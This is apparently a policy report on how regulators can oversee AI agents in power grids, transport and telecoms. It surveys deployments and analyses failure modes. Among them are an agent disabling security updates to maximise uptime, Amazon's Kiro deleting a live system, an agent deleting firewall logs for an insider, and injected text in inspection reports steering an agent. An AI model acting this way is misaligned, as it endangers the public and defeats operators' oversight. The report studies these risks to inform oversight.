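# AI agents in critical infrastructure: how regulators can oversee fast systems that cross borders

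## What are AI agents and critical infrastructure, and who regulates them?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out steps without a person approving each one. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm health, safety, security or the economy, such as power grids, railways and telephone networks. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists the eleven sectors that a 2022 European Union directive covers, including energy, transport, drinking water, banking and space.

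Operators, the companies and public bodies that run this infrastructure, have automated it for decades. Their control software mostly follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. With an agent, engineers supply a goal and a set of tools, and the software works out the steps. This makes agents useful for jobs that nobody could fully script, but it also means that nobody, including the regulator, knows beforehand everything an agent will do.

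### The parts of an agent

There is no single accepted definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and describes agents by their components. The five that matter most for this report are a model, tools, a goal, memory and permissions.

The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. It takes in the request and the situation and proposes a next step. Tools are the programs it can call. On a power grid, these might include a power-flow solver, which calculates how much power each line carries, or a command that changes a power station's output. The goal can name an outcome and leave the method open. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies,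 gives the example "minimise downtime for this server".

In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) describe connecting an agent to simulation software for planning studies at RTE, the operator of France's high-voltage grid, where they work. The system is not yet in operational use. Most such connections treat each tool call as independent of earlier ones, but a grid study loads a network, changes it, simulates it and changes it again. They therefore had to build a store that keeps the altered network from one call to the next.

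Permissions determine what an agent may read, change or switch. Picault and Goubet want them to match the user's job, so that grid operators cannot use the agent to reach the tools planners use to alter the network's structure. IMDA separates permissions from autonomy, which is how far the agent may decide for itself and how often a person must approve. An agent with read-only access cannot move any equipment, however freely it plans, but one with authority to open circuit breakers can cut off customers even if it follows a strict procedure. Permissions are also easier for an outsider to check because they are recorded in an access list, while autonomy depends partly on how the model behaves.

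### One overloaded line, four kinds of software

Electricity flows along every available path at once. When one line drops out, its share moves to the remaining lines, and one of those may then carry more than its rating. That line heats and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it too if nobody reduces its load. Control-room staff usually respond by turning some power stations down and others up, which engineers call redispatch. They can also switch lines to reroute the flow or, as a last resort, cut off customers. Some countries need a great deal of redispatch. RTE (2025) put the German total at 24 to 32 terawatt-hours a year between 2020 and 2023, against about 2 in France in 2024.

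Fixed automation handles the overload with a method that engineers chose in advance. One common form in North America is the remedial action scheme. NERC (2014), the body that writes the continent's grid reliability standards, proposed to define it as a scheme that detects predetermined conditions and automatically takes corrective action, such as disconnecting a generator. For example, a scheme might disconnect generator C whenever line A fails while line B is above its limit. Some fixed automation does more calculation. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes RTE's planned controller for three small zones, which would send orders to a battery and to power plants every five seconds. Such a controller calculates the best action each time, but engineers chose its objective, its equations and its list of possible actions, so it cannot use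 a remedy outside that list.

Predictive machine learning finds patterns in past data and produces a forecast or a warning, such as that a power line will probably exceed its limit at six this evening. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers tools of this general kind, including some that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. The staff still choose the remedy and carry it out.

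A chatbot would answer a typed question about the overload in prose, perhaps suggesting which power station to turn down. It changes nothing on the grid, and its errors can be hard to spot. In an example from *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026), a language model on its own answered a question about a circuit from memory and gave the wrong figure for the power lost. An agent given the same question ran a power-flow solver and got the right figure.

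An agent can also act on the answer. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that repairs faults on a simulated grid. It examines the network and classifies the fault. Then it picks a remedy, such as adjusting a generator or switching a line, applies it in the simulator, recalculates the flows and checks whether any limit is still broken. If so, it tries something else, for up to 50 rounds. The researchers ran 39 scenarios, including overloaded lines, voltages out of range and networks for which the solver could find no solution. The agent cleared every violation in 17 of them. The language model did so in 3 when it had no simulator and was allowed only one repair.

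That comparison somewhat favors the agent, since the alternative had one attempt and no way to check it. The agent also did worse on larger networks, succeeding in 8 of 13 scenarios with 14 nodes but 3 of 13 with 57, which is still far smaller than a national grid. But GPT-4o was an old model by July 2026, and newer ones may do much better. For a regulator, the method matters more than the score, because the software acts, measures the result and acts again with no person involved between rounds.

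Real products don't fit neatly into these categories. IMDA observes that most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy. To classify a system, it helps to find out whether engineers chose the action in advance and whether it takes effect without a person's involvement.

### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort an organisation's systems into levels, from field devices at 0 to business networks at 4 and 5. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used the model to sort AI applications in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The table gives one of their examples for each level.

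| Level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | The devices supply data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate one process or line | A small pre-trained model inside the controller detects anomalies |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and staff screens for one process | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
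| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, with its stored operating data | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | AI agents and language models improve business workflows |

In the agencies' table, AI agents appear by name only in the row that covers levels 4 and 5. The agencies typically place predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where the language models may work on data copied out of the operational technology (OT) network.

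The level matters because it shows how close the software is to physical equipment. A mistake on the corporate network produces a bad report or a badly timed work order, which somebody has a chance to catch, while a mistake in a local controller can move a valve or a switch before anyone notices. But how far the software can reach depends on its permissions, not its level. If an agent on a business server has a password for the supervisory system, it can do whatever that system can do, and a regulator would be wise to treat it as a level 2 system regardless of where it appears on the network diagram. This is one reason the agencies prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without opening a standing route back in.

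### Functional safety and separate protection

Functional safety is an older engineering discipline that aims to make equipment fail without harming people or property. IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical technology, defines it more precisely as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar performs a safety function. Heat-resistant insulation also protects people, but it does not respond to inputs, so an older guide, *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, excludes it from functional safety.

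The IEC grades the target for each safety function from safety integrity level 1, which cuts risk by a factor of 10 to 100, up to level 4, which cuts it by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. For example, if an accident that kills one person would happen about every 10 years, a level 1 function with a factor of 80 would reduce that to about once every 800 years, but the accident would be just as deadly.

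To justify such a figure, engineers have to show how often the function will fail when needed. For a part that wears out, they can use failure records. But software fails because of errors in the specification or the code, which the IEC counts among the systematic failures that led it to create the levels. The calculation is even harder for an LLM because, as CISA and its partners point out, developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs.

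Engineers keep protective devices separate from control software because a single fault can disable both if they run on the same computer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria for reactors require the protection system to be separate enough to survive the failure of any single control component, and to enter a safe state if it loses power or connection. On a power grid, protective relays in substations measure current or voltage locally and can trip a breaker regardless of what the control-room software is doing.

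The same arrangement can protect equipment that an agent controls. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers the use of non-AI safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. These functions are probably the best protection available against a single dangerous command, but they may not prevent a cascading failure, in which the loss of one component overloads or disables others in turn. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line protects that line but shifts its load onto neighbouring lines, so a city can lose power even if every relay works as designed.

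### Four kinds of regulator

An agent that relieves overloaded lines could fall to four different kinds of regulator, and their powers have little in common.

A sector safety or reliability regulator oversees the physical service. It can normally set binding technical standards, inspect operators and fine them. Where operators need a licence, as in nuclear power, it can also suspend the licence or order equipment out of service. For the US grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC certified NERC as the country's electric reliability organisation in 2006, according to NERC. FERC's *Order No. 818* (2015), for example, approved standards for emergency operations and for cutting off customers when voltage falls too low, and a revised definition of "remedial action scheme".

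An economic regulator sets or caps what an operator may charge and decides which investments customers will pay for. For example, the French energy regulator, CRE, issued a decision in December 2017 on RTE's battery-controller project, for which RTE (2018) budgeted about €80 million. RTE planned to run the batteries itself for three years and then buy the service from other companies. An economic regulator could refuse to let an operator recover the cost of an agent, or attach conditions to it, but would not normally judge whether the agent was safe. One institution can hold both roles, as FERC does, since it also regulates wholesale electricity rates.

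Cybersecurity authorities deal with intruders and the weaknesses that let them in. Many mainly advise. For example, CISA and its partners state that their 2025 guidance is entirely voluntary. Where the law gives these authorities more power, they can typically demand incident reports, order security audits and require operators to fix what the audits find.

AI regulators are the newest group, and they focus much of their attention on providers, the companies that supply the model or the agent built on it. The EU's AI Act is the main example. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, its requirements for high-risk systems include documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Safety components in electricity supply count as high-risk. Regulators enforcing such a law can usually also order non-compliant systems off the market. Singapore's IMDA also has a framework for agents,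 but it consists of recommendations.

A grid regulator can give orders to the grid operator but often has no direct authority over the AI provider. An AI regulator may understand the model well but know little about what happens when a power line trips.

### Speed and borders

This division of labour has two problems, and the first is speed. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes how RTE arranges grid control by time: substation protection acts in milliseconds, automatic control of a local area in seconds, and the control room over minutes to days. Regulators usually rely on standards, inspections and penalties, which work more slowly than any of these.

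LLM-based agents are not especially fast. When Rojas and colleagues had an agent schedule electric-car charging, it took about 30 seconds to do a calculation that the solver alone finished in under one second. They list real-time control and the coordination of protective equipment as open problems. The agent's pace is fast enough for a control room, but once it sends an instruction, the grid responds as quickly as electricity and the automated controls allow. CISA and its partners warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before staff notice them.

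The other problem is that an agent may run in one country and act on infrastructure in another. The country of operation is the one whose infrastructure the agent acts on and whose residents are affected if it fails. The host country is the one where the model runs or whose law binds its provider. When these are different countries, the only regulator with authority over the provider may have no duty to the people affected. CISA and its partners also caution operators that a foreign supplier may have to follow its own government's directions, even against the operator's interests. Rojas and colleagues note that a utility can run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. This avoids part of the problem for some operators by keeping the model in the country of operation, but the company that trained it may still be abroad, beyond the grid regulator's reach.

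## Where do AI agents already work in power, transport and communications?

By late 2026, AI agents drive taxis and adjust parts of some phone networks without human approval. On power grids, AI mostly forecasts and advises. Software informs when it supplies a forecast or an analysis, and it recommends when it proposes an action for a person to carry out. Some agents act after a person approves, and others act alone. A claim of deployment means little until you know which of these applies, and whether the system is in live use, in a trial, in a laboratory or only announced.

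### Power: forecasts and priorities

Electric utilities mainly use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). The forecasts inform staff, who still decide which power stations to run. Maintenance rankings have a little more influence, since a busy crew will probably follow the list most days.

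Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade outlet's coverage, describes several projects. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on forecasting. National Grid's partnership with GridCARE could shorten the wait for large New York customers seeking a grid connection. Neither job requires authority to switch anything on or off. Portland General Electric has invested in "AI-powered flexibility" so that data centres can connect sooner. This may come closer to control, because flexibility often means raising or lowering customers' demand.

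One expert told Wilden that few utilities could work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but it is plausible. To reconstruct an agent's decision, a utility would have to keep the data the agent read, every tool call with its result, and the version of the model and instructions in use at the time. An ordinary computer log may hold only the login and the command.

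The gap matters little for a forecast, which staff can compare with actual demand the next day. It would be serious for an agent that switched equipment, because investigators would need to separate its actions from those of the control room and the automatic protection. Wilden lists outputs that nobody can audit among the obstacles to wider use. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's regulators have begun examining utilities' growing dependence on AI.

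Utilities are also slow to adopt new technology of any kind. Roberts (2026), in *Why can't utilities innovate?*, observes that each wants to be the third to adopt a technology, so better software tends to stay in pilots. In the same interview, Quinn Nakayama of the Californian utility PG&E suggests paying somebody to go first. Customers would probably fund that payment, so an economic regulator could end up deciding how quickly AI reaches the grid.

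The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds more ambitious tools, which would use AI to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support control-room staff in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Supporting staff means informing or recommending, but managing grid operations could mean any level of authority. Funding is also better evidence of what the department wants than of what control rooms use. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), department officials describe a more modest current use of AI, which helps them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another.

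Equipment suppliers are also cautious, at least in public. In Larson's *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operating data. Siemens Energy has an interest in that view because it sells power-plant equipment, but his argument also suggests that the company does not expect AI to replace conventional control soon.

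### Research agents that call power-flow solvers

Researchers have given agents more to do, mostly on simulated networks. They usually leave the arithmetic to other software instead of the language model. Rojas and colleagues make it a rule that the system reports a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. The language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the result. A solver does the calculation, and a separate check compares the answer with physical and operating limits. If the check fails, the software tries again a limited number of times or returns a failure message.

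In their tests, an agent that followed the rule when scheduling electric-car charging matched the best schedule a conventional optimiser could find, while a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered. Another research system in their survey, Grid-Agent, uses one agent to plan a fix and a second to test it in an isolated simulation. But Rojas and colleagues write that agents' skills have "barely reached" engineering work that requires verified calculation.

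GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, has two main agents (Jin, Kim and Kwon, *GridMind*, 2025). One calculates optimal power flow, the cheapest combination of power-station outputs that respects the network's limits. The other does contingency analysis, which checks whether the network can cope with the loss of each line or transformer, one at a time. A planner sends each request to the right agent, and a coordinator passes results between them.

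Suppose an engineer wants to know which equipment matters most in a standard test network with 118 nodes. The published logs make it possible to follow the work:

1. The engineer types a short request to solve the network. The language model recognises which network this is and calls the solver tool.
2. The tool loads the network, which has 53 generators, 173 lines, 13 transformers and 4,242 megawatts of demand.
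3. The solver searches for the cheapest generator settings. It finds a solution at the first attempt, in about 3.4 seconds.
4. A checking routine scores the solution at 7.2 out of 10, and the language model writes a summary. The whole request takes about 33 seconds, and the language model's final response accounts for most of it.
5. The engineer asks for the most critical outages. The second agent removes each of the 186 lines and transformers in turn and recalculates the flows.
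6. The language model ranks the outages and suggests remedies, such as raising the voltage settings of nearby generators or adding capacitors.

GridMind provides information and recommendations. It can change the demand at a node in a simulator, but it is not connected to a real grid.

Jin and colleagues tested it with six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on networks of 14 to 300 nodes. All six solved the 118-node network every time, and solving time did not clearly increase with network size. On the outage question, five of the six named the same five critical lines and the same worst overload, 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, named one different line and put the worst overload at 165%. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because all six models used the same solver and the researchers had no reference answer for the ranking.

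Generation has to equal demand plus losses, but in the logged run the power stations produced 374 megawatts less than customers used, a gap of nearly 9%. GridMind noted the gap, suggested that it might be a reporting error and advised the engineer to check. In the same run, no line overloaded after any of the 186 outages, and the busiest equipment in two of the outages examined in detail ran at less than 5% of its rating. These results are hard to reconcile with a worst overload of 137% on the same network, and Jin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

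The network was simulated, so no one could have been hurt. But the engineer received a fluent answer that recommended investments based on a faulty calculation. The checking routine produced a score when it should probably have stopped the process. An agent with authority to act would need a check that can block its actions.

### Driverless taxis: acting alone in public

A driverless taxi is the clearest case of an AI agent acting alone in public. The passenger gives a destination, and the software chooses every turn, lane change and stop. Making those choices makes the taxi an agent, even if it contains no chatbot-style language model.

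Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service reached 14 US cities in September, when it opened rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleet was about a quarter smaller in late 2025, when a recall notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covered 3,067 of the company's driverless vehicles.

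Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). To meet the first target, it would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks, after growing it by about 30% in a year. Waymo has raised $5 billion in debt, which may be enough to fund the expansion, but a regulator planning inspections should use the current fleet of 4,000.

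California publishes the best data on how these cars operate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the state regulator's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 4.08 million driverless rides in those three months, including about 51,000 a day in September. The cars drove 33.3 million miles, 47.9% of them without a passenger. They had 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so the rate does not measure injuries or fault.

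Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how remote assistants help its cars without watching them continuously. When the driving software is uncertain about a situation, it requests advice from an assistant, and it can use or reject the answer. This reverses the usual arrangement in a control room, where software advises and a person decides. In February about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

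Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California during the quarter, about four per 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter, even though much of the additional driving was without passengers. If that rate holds, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need several times as many remote assistants, unless the software improves or the cars drive less.

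Waymo told a US senator that it does not use remote driving for its robotaxis. Some US-based remote staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but the company said they had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This limits the harm remote staff could do by mistake, but it also means they cannot take over the driving when the software fails.

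Other companies may work differently. Senator Edward Markey put 14 questions to Waymo and six other companies, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, on topics such as how often people intervene and where those people are based. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported wide variation in safety practices and a "stunning lack of transparency". Markey is a critic of the industry, and the wording reflects that. But the problem is real, because two fleets that both look driverless from the pavement can rely on people to very different degrees.

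Baidu's Apollo Go, the large Chinese robotaxi service, is harder to measure. Its 30 cities are at different stages, some only testing, and Baidu has not disclosed the size of its Shenzhen fleet, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis in the Chinese business press. The 30 cities Baidu advertises therefore cannot be compared directly with Waymo's 14, all of which offer rides to the public.

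*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, and that fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the quarter before. The Chinese company also carries paying passengers abroad in driverless cars, in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet. It is testing in London and Hong Kong. In Wuhan, where the business had been strongest, the company suspended commercial service across the city after many cars stopped abnormally in late March. By November it was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return.

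### Communications: autonomy one job at a time

Telecoms companies define autonomy unusually precisely. TM Forum, their industry association, grades networks from Level 0, where staff do the work by hand with some help from monitoring software, to Level 5, where the network runs itself. Telecoms Tech News (2026) lists the five jobs the grades cover: noticing what is happening, working out why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. At Level 4 the software does the first four jobs and shares goal-setting with people, while at Level 5 it also sets its own goals.

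Level 4 also applies only to selected scenarios. A scenario is one type of work in one part of the network, such as handling faults in the radio access network (the masts and antennas that connect customers' phones). A "Level 4 network" may therefore have only one highly automated task, while staff do nearly everything else by hand.

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned the country's first Level 4 validation with its supplier Ericsson in June 2026. The validation covers a weather problem called atmospheric ducting, in which the air bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. Ericsson says an AI agent turns a goal for service quality into tasks, predicts when the signal will worsen and isolates the cause. It then generates and applies a fix, with automatic rollback, and no person intervenes in the "standard operational flow".

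The phrase "standard operational flow" is an important qualification, because unusual cases still need a person. The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 telecoms operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exceptions. An agent may well act alone on routine cases and wait for approval on unusual ones, so a regulator would want to know how often unusual cases occur and who is on shift when they do. The validation establishes what NBN Co's system can do but doesn't measure how much the service improved.

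China Mobile has reported the most substantial results from live operation. The company says it cut back-office operations and maintenance staffing by more than 30% after its network operations centres reached Level 4, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. The average time to repair faults and resolve complaints also fell by 30%. These figures compare the company before and after a broad programme, so they do not isolate what the agents contributed. The staffing cut also raises a safety concern, because if an agent stops working, the company needs staff who know how to run the network without it, and it now has fewer of them.

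During a severe US winter storm in January 2026, when more than a million customers lost power, T-Mobile used its autonomous network to make about 30,000 antenna adjustments, according to its technology chief, John Saw. No team could have considered each change individually in that time, so the software must have had considerable freedom, even if engineers set limits or approved batches. Telkomsel's predictive system cut lost wireless traffic by 12.6% and repair times by 6% in eastern Indonesia, but this was in a trial. Indosat's head of operations transformation reported a 15% cut in repair times, also from a test, a collaborative proof of concept, TM Forum writes.

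By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators. Denmark's TDC Net received the first, for saving energy in its radio network, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. Most operators are between Levels 2 and 3 across their operations as a whole. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. In a sample this small, that rise amounts to two or three people.

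Accenture rates telecoms companies far lower, with 79% at Level 0 or 1. Differences in the companies surveyed might explain part of the gap, but TM Forum has also found its own assessment tool too subjective and is revising it. The validations for single jobs are more useful than either average because an outsider has checked a defined system.

### How agentic is infrastructure?

The table sorts the main uses by what the software may do and how good the evidence is.

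| Sector | Use | Authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Demand forecasts and maintenance priorities | Informs or recommends | Live use at utilities (Wilden) |
| Power | Real-time support for control-room staff | Informs or recommends | Government funding (Larson) |
| Power | Dispatch and outage studies with GridMind | Informs and recommends | Research prototype on test networks (Jin and colleagues) |
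| Power | Repairing faults on a simulated grid | Acts alone, in simulation only | Research prototype, 17 of 39 cases repaired (Rojas and colleagues) |
| Transport | Waymo's driverless taxis | Acts alone, with remote advice on request | Live use, about 4,000 vehicles, with official data in California (DiMauro; Hubbard) |
| Transport | Apollo Go's driverless taxis | Acts alone in some cities | Live in Shenzhen and Dubai, testing in London and Hong Kong (杨) |
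| Communications | NBN Co's response to signal-bending weather | Acts alone in routine cases | Level 4 validation for one job (Telecoms Tech News) |
| Communications | Exceptions in network operations | A person reviews | TeckNexus's tracking of 50 operators (Telecoms Tech News) |
| Communications | China Mobile's network operations centres | Acts alone in Level 4 scenarios | Live use, with the company's before-and-after figures (Fierce Network) |
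| Communications | Telkomsel's predictive operations | Not clear | Regional trial (Fierce Network) |

The claim that infrastructure is becoming "increasingly agentic" is true of driverless taxis, which drive without human approval and whose fleets are growing. It is partly true of telecoms, where agents have real authority over narrow jobs but the overall figures have barely changed. For power grids, it is mostly a prediction. Utilities are using more AI, but uses such as forecasting demand don't give software any authority, and the agents that repair grids do so in simulators.

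One likely reason for the difference is how easily mistakes can be undone in each system. A phone network can restore an antenna's previous settings, and a car can usually stop. A wrong switching action on a grid can set off automatic protection elsewhere before anyone can reverse it. But stopping is not always a safe fallback for cars, as Wuhan showed, because large numbers of them stopping is itself a failure.

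Grid operators could hand control to AI agents faster than these adoption figures suggest. Building a fleet of driverless taxis requires factories and years of work, and each new city needs preparation, but an agent that already recommends redispatch to control-room staff may need only a new permission to send the instructions itself. Counting AI installations would miss that change, so regulators would do better to require operators to report whenever they give an agent authority to act.

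## How can an agent's mistake become an infrastructure failure?

An agent's mistake becomes an infrastructure failure when the agent has the authority to act on it and nothing else contains the effects. By early December 2026, no public investigation had traced a major power, transport or communications outage to an AI agent. The closest case was in Wuhan in March, when many of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped, but that halted a taxi service rather than the city's whole transport system. The evidence therefore consists of smaller incidents, large outages with other causes, and calculations.

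### The outages of November 2026

Three large US failures within five days led many people to suspect AI. Microsoft's email and Teams services failed on November 12. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide. On November 16, JPMorgan Chase's banking systems had trouble for hours. *The Trump White House is starting to admit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed "super intelligence", citing an unnamed contact in the technology industry.

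The organisations gave other explanations. Chase and Microsoft each blamed a software bug, and Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. L3Harris (2026), the contractor for the FAA's network, found that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The routers flooded the network with messages. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the trouble spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres and that traffic resumed nearly five hours later.

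The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg he doubted the companies were being fully candid. He may be right, but L3Harris's account is specific enough for the FAA to check, and Mullin offered no evidence for his account.

AI may have contributed less directly. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the US National Security Agency linked some outages to rushed fixes for software flaws that AI had found. Such a fix could explain the problems at Chase, which an FBI official traced to software released the same day. It is a less likely explanation for Microsoft's, because that bug had been in place since July. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found little sign of a wider trend. Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, had its busiest US week in a year, but it counted only three major outages in 30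 days, compared with the usual five.

### How an agent goes wrong

An agent acts on a description of the system that can be wrong. If a faulty sensor shows an open circuit breaker as closed, an agent may schedule power over a line that cannot carry any. Language models can also introduce errors. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that a model may fill a gap in its knowledge with a plausible guess. Even an agent with good tools may rely on what the model learned in training, and its output often doesn't show this. It could use a line's usual rating on a hot day when the safe rating is lower.

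Accurate data can also support the wrong conclusion. During Microsoft's outage, the working servers were under unusually heavy load, which could have meant more traffic or fewer servers. Engineers took about three hours from the first high-priority alert to establish that servers had dropped out, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). An agent that mistook the heavy load for a surge in demand could have carried out a plan designed for a surge when the problem was missing servers.

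Sometimes an agent reads the situation correctly but meets its goal in a harmful way, which researchers call specification gaming. In an example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because installing them requires a restart. On a railway's signalling servers, this would look like success for months, while intruders could exploit every unpatched weakness.

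That example is hypothetical, and a current model would probably recognise the problem. Less familiar trade-offs are harder to anticipate. A water company might tell an agent to cut pumping costs while keeping pressure within limits. The agent could keep every pressure reading acceptable but let the storage tanks run low each night, when demand is small, leaving too little water for a large fire. To prevent this, the company would have to think of the fire reserve in advance and write it into the goal.

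Permissions determine how much damage such a choice can do. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and therefore has permission to write almost anywhere on company devices. An insider asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. In a power company, an agent that schedules maintenance needs to read equipment data and write work orders. If it runs under an engineer's full account, it may also be able to change the settings of protective relays. Its mistakes can then leave a line unprotected, rather than only wasting a crew's afternoon on a wrong work order.

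Permissions were central to the best-documented outage involving an agent. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called it a brief event and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions.

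The two accounts are compatible on the main point. An agent can choose a drastic remedy, and loose access controls can let it proceed. Amazon is right that better controls would have prevented the outage, but the agent's choice still matters. Few engineers would delete a live system to fix a problem in it, so an operator that bases an agent's permissions on what a sensible employee would do may make them too broad.

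Outsiders can also influence an agent through the data it reads. A language model receives its instructions and its data as text, and it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Suppose an agent reads contractors' inspection reports and decides which transformers to take out of service. Someone who can alter a report might steer that decision without entering the operator's network. Staff have a chance to notice if the agent can only advise, but if it can act, the logs record the action under the agent's valid identity, and investigators may take longer to suspect an intruder.

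Attackers are also using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026) reports a December 5 FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Some groups already know a good deal about physical equipment. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) describes state-backed and criminal groups that steal configuration files and alarm data to learn how industrial processes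 work. One of them attacked renewable energy systems in Poland in December 2025. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial cybersecurity, and does not attribute that attack to AI. But AI could make this slow preparatory work cheaper, and an operator's own agent would be valuable to capture because it holds passwords and information about the plant.

### Errors that pass between agents

When operators divide a job among several agents, one agent's wrong output can become the next one's input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, cite a study in which about a third of failures in such systems came from poor coordination, such as agents withholding information or not asking for clarification. In another experiment they cite, one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result.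 A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

On a power grid, the chain might run like this:

1. A forecasting agent predicts low demand tonight. Its data leaves out one district, where the meters are offline, but its summary doesn't mention the gap.
2. A maintenance agent reads the summary, assumes that it covers the whole city and approves taking a line out of service.
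3. A switching agent sees an approved request and opens the breakers.
4. Demand in the missing district rises, and the remaining lines carry more than anyone planned.

The second and third agents did their jobs correctly given the information they had. A person in the second role might have made the same assumption, but might also have heard about the meters from a colleague. Agents usually receive only what the previous agent passes on, unless engineers give them a way to check.

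Agents can also overload a system by sending too many messages. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a small coordination flaw that makes agents repeatedly plan the same task and pass pieces of it back and forth until the computers run short of capacity. The FAA's trouble, which involved no AI, shows how much damage a flood of messages can do to older equipment.

### A cascade across three lines

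A mistake can be dangerous without breaking any limit. Suppose three identical power lines bring electricity from distant power stations to a city. Each is rated to carry at most 500 megawatts (MW) continuously. Together they carry 1,200 MW, or 400 MW each. That is 80% of the rating, so every reading in the control room looks normal.

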